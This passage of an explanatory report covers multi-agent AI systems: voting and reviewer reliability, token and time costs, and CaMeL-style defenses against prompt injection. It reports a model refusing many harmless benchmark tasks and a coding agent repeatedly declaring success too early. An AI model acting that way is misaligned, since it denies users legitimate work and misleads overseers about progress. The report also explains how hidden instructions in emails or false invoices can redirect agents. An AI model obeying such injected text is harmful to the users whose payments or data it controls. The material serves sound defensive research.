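A lead of three votes requires at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The shortest answer in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the system probably wrote at least 800 million tokens. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost per step would rise slowly for much longer tasks. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves each agent makes, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match on every move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to measure how reliably models carry out a long procedure.

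The method needs a known procedure because someone has to divide the task into small steps, and each step needs an answer that independent attempts will reproduce exactly. Programming tasks rarely meet the second requirement, since two good versions of a program rarely match word for word. In a preliminary experiment, agents broke multiplication problems into steps themselves and voted on how to do so as well as on the answers. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. That removes part of the first requirement, but the experiment didn't test the second, because a multiplication problem has a single right answer.

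The handoffs also have to preserve nearly everything. Anchan and Sen show that with L steps and a loss of h at each handoff, the chance of success can't exceed

e^(−(L − 1)h),

however good the voting is. If one handoff in 100,000 lost something essential, a million-step run would succeed less than 0.01% of the time. An even chance would require a loss below about seven in ten million. Meyerson and colleagues could meet this condition because the positions of 20 disks, along with the previous move, are all the next agent needs to know. An email thread or a software project has no such compact description.

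### Copies that make the same mistake

The voting formula assumes that each attempt fails independently. That was nearly true for most moves in the puzzle. In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong both times. But one move in the full run took 18 votes to settle. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, both agents read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so they moved the same wrong disk to the same peg. They then added the disk to opposite ends of the list, so the software counted their answers as different. If they had written the position the same way, the wrong votes would have counted together.

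To reduce shared errors, the software discarded any answer that was badly formatted or exceeded 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Discarding such answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Voting failed much sooner on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n checkers have to swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé also gave each agent one move and the full position, and required the chosen move to lead by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13, which takes only 195 moves.

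Most moves were easy for o4-mini, but a few were very hard. On the hardest ones, it usually dropped a checker when it had to write out a long row of the same color. Suppose a model gets such a move right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the correct one wins 23% of the time. If it needs a ten-vote lead, the correct one wins less than 2% of the time. More voting therefore makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and the next agent can't detect the mistake because it receives only the wrong position.

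Pushkin and Abbé's solution gives the agents more context. When the votes on a move disagree, agents predict eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it. The software rejects predictions that conflict with moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. This raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from zero to 76%, but used about 7.0 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting. The result suggests a limit on how far a component's context can be restricted, because a component given only its own step can be highly reliable on average and still have no way to recover from a hard step.

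Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. They largely did in Checkers Jumping, but the evidence from question answering is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

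*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote picked the right answer for only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, which probably lowered its score.

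### More votes or more thinking?

Anchan and Sen use shared failures to compare voting among N answers with letting one agent think N times as long, which uses the same computation. Both methods eventually stop improving. Longer thinking leaves some problems unsolved, and voting can't correct mistakes that most copies of the agent share.

In their simplest model, all copies give the same result with probability ρ, and that result is wrong with probability ε. Otherwise, each copy fails independently with probability ε. The correlation between any two copies' failures is then ρ. If ε is below one half, the error rate approaches ρ × ε as votes are added, because voting removes only the independent failures.

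Suppose an agent gets a ledger transaction wrong 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between attempts. Voting can reduce the error rate to 0.12 × 5.5%, or about 0.7%, but the limit also depends on the pattern in which attempts share failures. Anchan and Sen prove that for these two values the limit is never above 3.1%. If an agent with unlimited thinking time still fails more often than that, voting with enough samples has a lower error rate, whatever the pattern. The 5.5% and 0.12 are illustrative, though similar to the values in their pilot.

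A second example shows where the preference reverses. One agent fails 16.1% of the time with a normal budget and 8% with unlimited thinking. The table gives error rates calculated from their equations.

| Method | Three times the budget | Unlimited budget |
|---|---|---|
| One agent thinking longer | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Voting, correlation 0 | 6.9% | 0% |
| Voting, correlation 0.2 | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Voting, correlation 0.5 | 11.5% | 8.05% |
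| Voting, correlation 0.8 | 14.3% | 12.9% |

With an unlimited budget, the two methods perform equally well at a correlation of 8.0 / 16.1, or about 0.497. Above that, one agent thinking longer does better. The threshold depends on how much a particular model gains from thinking, so a developer would have to measure it for each task. The calculation also treats all wrong answers as the same answer. If the copies make different mistakes, the correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes.

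### Debate against voting

A vote ignores the reasons behind each answer, so agents might do better if they read one another's answers and reconsidered. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this kind of debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds and used three patterns of communication. The table shows average accuracy.

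| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's result depends heavily on one benchmark. On simple arithmetic, voting scored 99% and the form of debate with the best average scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that form of debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. The experiment gives little reason to use debate instead of voting, but it doesn't show that debate generally does harm.

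Choi and colleagues also explain why debate might add nothing. An agent's belief can be pictured as an urn with six balls for the correct answer and four for a wrong one. A peer with the same belief gives the correct answer 60% of the time, and the agent adds a ball for whichever answer it receives. On average, the urn then holds 6.6 correct balls out of 11, which is still 60%. This makes the belief a martingale, a process whose expected value stays the same. By contrast, a majority vote among five independent agents with this belief is right 68% of the time.

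The result holds only if right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the correct answer rises when agents give more weight to confident answers, provided that confident answers are more likely to be right. More varied starting answers also help, because at least one is more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' theory with one by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can outperform the initial vote under certain conditions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether agents can recognize a better answer.

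### Does a fresh reviewer catch more?

A reviewer can correct mistakes that a vote can't, as long as it doesn't share them. Suppose a step fails 5% of the time, a reviewer catches 80% of the failures, and each one it catches leads to a retry as reliable as the first attempt. The step then fails

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 1.2%

of the time, and a 20-step task succeeds 79% of the time instead of 36%. If the reviewer shares the cause of half the failures, it catches only 40% of them, and the task succeeds 53% of the time. This calculation follows Anchan and Sen's model, in which a reviewer never spoils a correct answer.

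Models seem to be worse at finding errors in their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their earlier outputs more favorably than identical outputs attributed to another model. An agent that receives work through a handoff should avoid this bias, since the work isn't presented as its own. But a second agent may not be necessary, since adding "Wait" after an error reduced the failure rate in *Self-Correction Bench* by 89.3%.

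In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared reviews inside and outside the original session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in total, made up of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song inserted five errors into each. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real errors. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which isn't significantly different from the fresh session's score.

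That last comparison excludes one run because Song couldn't confirm that the records contained unedited model output. With the run included, the fresh review would have a significant advantage. Even so, fresh reviews found only 27% of the inserted errors, far below the 80% in the example above.

The choice of reviewer model may matter more than whether the reviewer has a fresh context. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad math problems. A reviewer saw each problem and the end of the solution, and could send the solution back once with a critique.

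| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% | 668 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85% | 35% | 58% | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% | 3,511 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% | 1,353 |

As a reviewer, the solver's own model caught the most errors, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers. The solver kept its answer in 15 of those cases and switched to a wrong one in the other three. Only the gain with gpt-oss-20b as reviewer was statistically significant, and its lead over the same-model reviewer was not. A review by gpt-oss-20b used about as many tokens as five attempts at the problem, and Tanveer didn't test whether a vote among five attempts would have done as well.

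A reviewer that can rewrite the work has more chances to introduce errors. LeadDev's *Your AI coding agents might need an org chart* describes a test on 116 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% alone. When Codex with GPT-5.5 reviewed and rewrote its code, the pair solved 82.8%, because Codex fixed three failed solutions but broke 13 correct ones.

Anchan and Sen expect reviews to work better at a handoff than inside an agent's own context, and expect the advantage to grow as that context gets longer. They describe this as an untested hypothesis. A direct test would run the same review instructions in both places, on the same steps of a running task. Song's experiment comes closest, but it used finished pieces with inserted errors, and its evidence that a fresh session works better than a single self-review is inconclusive. In Tanveer's experiment, every reviewer worked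 outside the solver's context, so it can't show what effect the separation had.

A fresh context also can't supply missing evidence. If the email assistant's reviewer receives only the message "pay the printer £600", it can't discover the discount. It would need to open the older thread or compare the amount with an up-to-date price list.

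## What does coordination cost in tokens, time and money?

Votes, reviews and shared task lists can make a team of agents more reliable, but they all add model calls, as does dividing the task. Dividing the task can also save time and shorten the record that each agent has to reread. The net effect on tokens, time and money depends on how much the agents communicate, repeat work and wait.

### One question and three workers

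Suppose the small firm is choosing among three printing companies for next year, and an orchestrator assigns each company to a separate worker. Each worker's instructions and tool descriptions take 2,000 tokens. Each search adds 1,000 tokens to the worker's context, 200 written by the model and 800 returned by the search engine. After ten searches, the worker writes a 1,000-token report.

These numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. BestHub's *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperform Single Agents*, which summarizes Anthropic's advice, suggests using two to four agents for a comparison task, with 10 to 15 tool calls each. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a single planning call for a complex task sometimes takes 3,000 to 4,500 tokens.

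Most of a worker's tokens go into rereading its record. Over its eleven calls, it reads 77,000 tokens and writes 3,000.

| Part of the work | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Planning and assigning: the orchestrator writes a plan and three assignments | 4,000 |
| Repeated instructions: the workers read theirs 33 times in total | 66,000 |
| Searching, including rereading earlier results | 171,000 |
| Messages: the workers write three reports | 3,000 |
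| Merging: the orchestrator reads the reports and writes the answer | 8,000 |
| **Total if nothing goes wrong** | **252,000** |
| Duplicated work: one worker repeats two searches that another has done | 27,400 more |
| Retry: one worker fails at the end and starts over | 80,000 more |

Planning, messages and merging make up only 6% of the total. A single agent doing the same 30 searches would also reread the instructions, 31 times in all. It would carry all 30 results in one growing record and use 534,000 tokens, more than twice as many as the team. Short contexts saved tokens in the same way in the long ledger runs.

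*FlowPlan* (2026) notes that reusing recently processed text lowers the price of rereading it but not the number of tokens, so the team's saving in tokens doesn't carry over fully to money. Suppose reread text costs a tenth as much as new text, and text the model writes costs five times as much as new text. At $5 per million tokens of new text, the single agent costs $0.58 and the team $0.61. The team costs slightly more despite using fewer tokens, because it saves mostly on reread text, which is the cheapest kind.

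The single agent may also need fewer searches. If ten were enough for a good enough answer, it would use 80,000 tokens, less than a third of the team's total. A team can therefore be efficient at every step and still use more tokens because it does more work.

The team has a clearer advantage in time. If every call takes ten seconds, the single agent needs 5 minutes and 10 seconds, and the team needs 2 minutes and 10 seconds. But if one worker fails at the end and starts over, the orchestrator and the other two workers have to wait, and the answer takes four minutes. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that choosing a team design for accuracy and cost doesn't reliably control this delay. Taking delay into account cut total time by over 50%, with similar or better accuracy.

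### Where real teams spend their tokens

Real teams can spend much more than 6% of their tokens on coordination. *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured a system that designs a new team for each puzzle. The system spent 44% to 54% of its tokens designing the team and deciding which agent should act next, and the rest solving the puzzles. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that code-review systems with five agents used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run. Between 29% and 38% of those tokens were context that agents read but did not use.

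*Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) tracked the tokens that ChatDev, the imitation software company, used on 30 programming tasks with GPT-5. Code review used an average of 59.4% of the tokens, while writing the first version used 8.6% and design 2.4%. During review, a programmer agent and a reviewer agent pass the full code back and forth, so even a small correction means rereading everything. Input made up 53.9% of all tokens, which Salim and Khatoonabadi interpret as evidence of a "communication tax". But a single agent would also have to reread its code to review it, and the study had no single-agent control, so it doesn't show how many tokens teamwork added.

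Shorter messages between agents can reduce token use. In *What Should Agents Say?* (2026), agents share only their actions, the current state and reusable results, not their reasoning. They performed comparably with significantly fewer tokens.

Under a fixed token budget, overhead leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi subtracts the tokens used by instructions and message histories, then divides the remainder by the number of agents times the number of rounds. With 12,000 tokens, three agents, two rounds and 1,000 tokens of overhead per agent, each call has 1,500 tokens left, compared with 11,000 for a single agent answering in one call.

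### Anthropic's research system

The best-known commercial case for accepting this overhead is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. In this system, a lead agent sends subagents to search different parts of a topic. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

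In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. If those averages cover similar work, multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. The 90.2% gain comes from an internal evaluation without equal budgets, so we can't tell how much of it came from using multiple agents.

Anthropic says that teams "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem." On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. These are correlations, but they fit the pattern in controlled comparisons, where much of a team's apparent advantage came from extra attempts. Separate contexts may still help teams use those tokens well,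 because a single context was limited to 200,000 tokens. A single agent could get around that limit by keeping notes, though more slowly.

In *Anthropic*, software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. The lead agent started three to five subagents in parallel, and each subagent used at least three tools at once. Five subagents alone could cut the time by at most 80%, so a 90% reduction also depends on parallel tool calls, which a single agent can make too. Early versions wasted much of this capacity, sometimes creating 50 subagents for a simple question or letting agents distract each other with too many updates.

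### Delay from the framework

Some overhead comes from the software that connects the agents. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) tested nine frameworks with the model and task held fixed. The first test asked "What is 2+2?", which needs no coordination. A direct call to GPT-4o mini took 0.5 seconds. Most frameworks took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds, but Concordia, which is designed for social simulations, took 30.6 seconds, 62 times as long as the direct call.

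In Concordia, a "game master" model interprets every action and updates a shared world. Orogat and colleagues built a minimal version with the same structure but ordinary code in place of the game master, and it answered in about half a second. The 62-fold delay therefore comes from one framework's implementation and is weak evidence about agent teams in general.

A second test involved planning a four-day trip, with separate roles for the planner, flights, hotel and budget. In LangGraph, where the developer fixes the sequence in advance, the job took four model calls and 183 tokens. In CrewAI, where agents delegate to each other and call the model again after each tool result, it took seven calls and 3,140 tokens, about 17 times as many tokens. Fixing the sequence takes engineering time, which offsets part of LangGraph's saving in tokens.

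Adding CrewAI's planning step also made Claude Opus 5 take 9 to 15 times as long on mathematics and commonsense questions, without improving its accuracy. The largest slowdown for any model was 31-fold. The questions were short enough for a model to plan internally, so the result may not apply to large projects.

### What happens as teams grow

The number of possible conversations grows faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1) / 2 pairs, or 28 pairs for eight agents and 496 for 32. Orogat and colleagues measured token use on a task in which every agent had to agree on an answer. When all agents could communicate directly, a group of four used 24,000 tokens and a group of 100 used 2.6 million, which is 109 times as many tokens for 25 times as many agents.

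Limiting which agents could message each other didn't necessarily save tokens. When 100 agents in a sparse network could message only their neighbors, they used 10.7 million tokens over 15 rounds and still failed to agree. The fully connected group needed only three rounds. Sparse networks worked much better on tasks where each agent had to coordinate only with its neighbors. A safety designer who restricts communication would therefore need to know how far information has to travel through the network.

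*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which the study treats as the most efficient size, but total tokens rose with every increase in team size. For example, if one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 400,000 between them, use per agent would halve while the total quadrupled. Finding the best size would require dividing total tokens by the amount of successful work, but this part of the study didn't measure quality.

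Wu and colleagues also built a more structured team, in which a coordinator assigns specialist roles and limits direct messages. The team produced work of competitive quality with about as many tokens as other frameworks, but took longer. A coordinator can reduce conversations and still add delay, because more of the work passes through it.

### Two large coding runs

Projects with dozens or hundreds of agents show these costs at scale. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) reports that a much larger team of agents at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built a web browser, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

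| | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | Hundreds, with a peak of about 2,000 |
| Duration | Two weeks | About one week |
| Code | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Tokens | 2.14 billion | Trillions |
| Price | Just under $20,000 | Not published |

The peak of 2,000 comes from Willison's interview with Lin. Both projects produced working software with large teams, but neither had a single-agent control with the same model and budget, so we can't tell whether a single agent would have been cheaper or better.

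Carlini's agents had no orchestrator. Each one claimed a task by creating a text file, worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different subset.

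The finished compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Compiler engineer Chris Lattner compares it to "a competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*. It still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's even with GCC's optimizations switched off. Toward the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. About 93% of the tokens were input, and, as is typical for agents, far more tokens were read than written.

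In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recounts that Cursor first tried to build the browser with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5. The agent lost track of its work and repeatedly declared success too early. The first real team of agents did little better. Agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file that only one could edit at a time, and they often failed to release the lock. Twenty agents worked about as fast as one to three, and they avoided difficult tasks.

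In Cursor's final design, planners divided up the project, and each worker completed one task without talking to other workers or knowing about the larger system. The worker then sent its planner a single handoff with its results, concerns and any changes from the plan. The team peaked at about 1,000 code submissions per hour. Workers with a narrow view can therefore contribute to a very large project, although Cursor restricted their view to increase output, not for security.

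Checks were a major source of delay. Cursor initially had an integrator agent that reviewed and merged all changes, but hundreds of workers had to queue for it, so the team removed it. Requiring every submission to be error-free also slowed the project severely, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake. Lin's team instead accepted a low, steady error rate and suggested a final round of repairs before release. That tradeoff suits an experimental browser, but an agent that sends payments can't leave errors to be fixed later, so checks would slow it down more.

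### When the extra spending pays

Extra spending makes sense if the added chance of success times the value of success exceeds the added cost. If a team costs $3 more than a single agent and raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, a correct answer has to be worth more than $60. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems are viable only for tasks valuable enough to pay for the improvement. The team should also beat the best other use of the $3. For example, Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

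As in the controlled comparisons, the parts of the task also need to be separable. Otherwise, the firm pays for agents that wait for each other or do the same work. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a review of published results.

A deadline can justify using a team of agents even when the team is no more accurate than a single agent. Carlini's 16 agents worked for two weeks, so one agent might have needed up to 32 weeks to do the same work. It could have needed much less, since the 16 agents sometimes duplicated each other's work. But a company that needed the compiler within a month might reasonably have paid for that duplication.

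Developers also have to plan for costs that are hard to predict. *TokenCast* (2026) cites evidence that token use can vary up to 30-fold between runs of the same task. Saving a few cents on average matters little if an occasional run costs 30 times as much, so a spending limit may matter more than the choice of architecture. In the printer comparison, the parts can be done separately and the team saves three minutes, but a firm choosing a supplier for next year has little reason to pay for speed.

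## What do restrictions added for security cost?

Security restrictions reduce performance beyond the loss from coordination, by an amount that depends mainly on what the designer withholds. In the most direct test so far, giving each agent only some of the tools barely changed the success rate, but preventing the planning model from reading the data lowered it by 5 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

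### A planner that never reads the mail

Prompt injection works because the model that chooses an agent's next action also reads untrusted text. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models, which researchers call the dual-LLM or dual-model pattern. A privileged model, the planner, chooses tools based on the user's request, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a hidden instruction can't trigger a tool call because the planner never reads the text that contains it.

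The dual-model pattern is stricter than an email assistant split into a reader and a payer. In the email assistant, the payer still reads the reader's message, which could carry a malicious instruction from an email. In the dual-model pattern, the quarantined model's answer goes into a variable that the planner can refer to but not open. The planner can tell the software to "pay the amount in this variable" without reading the amount.

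CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, such as the amount on an invoice, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
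4. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records where it came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check the tags against a security policy. For example, a policy might allow private data to go only to people who are entitled to read it.

The separation guarantees that outside text can't add an action to the plan, a property called control-flow integrity. Outside text can still affect which of the planned branches the program takes and what values it puts into a tool call. For example, a false invoice could change the amount the assistant pays. The policies are meant to limit this kind of harm. Separation and policies each prevent some legitimate tasks, so an experiment's results depend on which of them the researchers switched on.

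### From one agent to a restricted team

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the performance lost in two steps, first from dividing the tools and then from adding separation. They started with AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which one agent holds all the tools. They first built MultiAgentDojo, a version in which an orchestrator passes the work to two to four specialists. In the office tasks, for example, one specialist handles email, another the calendar and another the files. They then turned every agent in the team into a CaMeL agent.

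Dividing the tools made almost no difference. Without CaMeL, the reported average over five models was 71.0% for the single agent and 71.7% for the team. (The five scores in the same table average 67.7% and 67.6%, but the conclusion is the same.) No model's score changed by more than 5.2 points. Each score had a margin of error between six and nine points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The AgentDojo tasks were also short, averaging about 3.5 steps according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), so a handoff had little history to lose.

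Separating the planner from the data reduced task completion much more. The table shows the share of legitimate MultiAgentDojo tasks that each team completed without an attack. In the last column, agents also had to send instructions and data to each other through separate channels, because protecting each agent individually left their communication vulnerable.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with secured messages |
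|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, all tasks | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, without refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 has two rows because it refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues count 52 refused tasks and also report results for the other 45. Over all 97 tasks, Fable 5 completed 67 without CaMeL and 52 with it. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 41 without CaMeL and 38 with it, a drop of 6.7 points. The second row leaves out most of the loss, since 12 of the 15 lost tasks were among those excluded. If Fable 5 refused more often when it ran inside CaMeL, those extra refusals are part of the performance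 loss CaMeL causes, at least on this benchmark.

Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the comparison on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment and a language model grades the results. They removed 29 of the 141 tasks because the data they needed didn't exist. On the remaining 112, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5's success rate fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, about as large a drop as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 87.5% to 82.1%.

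Securing the messages between agents lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this further drop modest and point out that the confidence intervals overlap for every model, but a difference can be real even when the intervals overlap. GPT-4.1 dropped from 64.3% to 48.2%, about 2.5 standard errors if the two sets of runs are independent. Two other models scored slightly higher with secured messages, which reduced the average drop. On MultiAgentDojo, the further drop averaged 8.7 points and was 7.2 points for GPT-5.5, so "modest" describes the AssetOpsBench result better than this one.

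None of these runs used security policies, so they measure the effect of separation alone. They also leave out some engineering work. An ordinary agent can call a tool and read the result, but a CaMeL planner has to write code that handles the result before the tool runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of the output format to every tool, which a developer would need to do only once for each set of tools.

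### Steps that only appear later

Most of the failures under CaMeL happened because the planner commits to a plan before anyone has read the data. Suppose the user of the email assistant writes, "Pay the printing company's latest invoice." The planner might write this program:

1. Find the newest invoice email from the printing company.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the amount.
3. Find earlier emails from the company, ask the quarantined model for any agreed discount, and subtract it.
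4. Pay the result to the company's account on the supplier list.

This works for the £600 invoice with the discount. The program pays £480, although the planner receives neither number. But suppose next month's email reads only, "Your invoice is ready. Please log in to our customer portal to download it." An ordinary agent would open the portal, download the invoice and pay it. The CaMeL program tries to extract an amount from the email, finds none and stops. The interpreter can't add a login step, and the planner receives no information that the task needs one.

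A careful planner could include a branch for invoices in a portal, but it would also need branches for a missing order number, a password on the attachment and every other surprise. If a task contains three surprises and the planner has an independent 80% chance of foreseeing each, the plan covers all three only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time.

Showing the email to the planner and letting it revise the plan would fix this, but a sentence in an email could then once again add an action, which the design is supposed to prevent. A request to log in and a malicious instruction are both outside text asking for something the user didn't mention. Better planning can reduce the number of lost tasks, but the security guarantee itself causes some of the loss. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research, likewise concludes that tasks whose sequence of actions must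 depend on untrusted data "cannot be expressed" in such designs.

### How common are such tasks?

Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through, so a defense can score well by sticking to its first plan. They built a harder benchmark, AgentDyn, with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that take 7.1 steps on average. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first.

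CaMeL and two other defenses that depend on an initial plan lost much of their utility on these tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested CaMeL on tasks from both benchmarks and found that it had 31.0% utility and blocked 99.3% of attacks. Nearly all the successes came from the AgentDojo tasks. Utility was zero in all three areas of AgentDyn because the planner couldn't turn the tasks into a complete plan.

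Neither benchmark measures how often an ordinary office would run into the problem. AgentDyn includes only tasks that require replanning, so a score of zero there is close to a worst case. AgentDojo's 6% is probably too low for work that involves unfamiliar websites and correspondence. A firm could find its own rate by reviewing its records. If a third of its invoices needed a step that no one could have foreseen, a strict planner would fail on about a third of them, plus any it got wrong for other reasons.

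The need to replan can't explain all of CaMeL's performance loss. With GPT-4.1, the CaMeL team completed 39 fewer MultiAgentDojo tasks than the unprotected team, but only six tasks require replanning. A program written in advance can also fail on a predictable sequence of steps if one of the results isn't what the planner expected. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe runs in which a specialist couldn't find data for the right machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator had already written its program, so it used the wrong data without detecting the mismatch. An agent that reads each result before choosing its next step might catch this error.

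### Planning for a screen that the planner can't see

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots seem hardest to restrict to a fixed plan, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepares branches for many possible screens in advance. At each point, the plan queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against an expectation and chooses one of these branches.

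The plans for computer use averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, while a typical CaMeL plan for AgentDojo has 52 lines and about four branches. The agent uses only about half of the plan in any given run. On 60 tasks that an unprotected agent had solved, a basic version of CaMeL succeeded on 11 within three attempts. It succeeded on 35 when the planner had detailed instructions on how to check the screen and recover from problems.

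Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model. That is, with five attempts at each task, the protected system solved 62 of the 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved. It solved only 31 (28%) on the first attempt and about 73% with 20 attempts. A fixed plan could therefore work for most of these tasks, but any one plan was likely to miss something. Retrying is reasonable for a task like changing a font, but not for sending a payment.

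The reported gain for smaller models also depends on extra attempts. An agent based on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model for computer use, scored 24.4% without protection and 29.0% with it. But the protected system had three attempts and a separate model to write its plans. On the first attempt, it solved 51 of the 339 automatically graded tasks, compared with 60 for the unprotected agent.

### The added cost of policies

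Policies can block tasks that separation alone would allow. For example, if a rule forbids payments to account numbers found in emails, the program cannot pay a new supplier whose number came by email, even if it extracted the number correctly.

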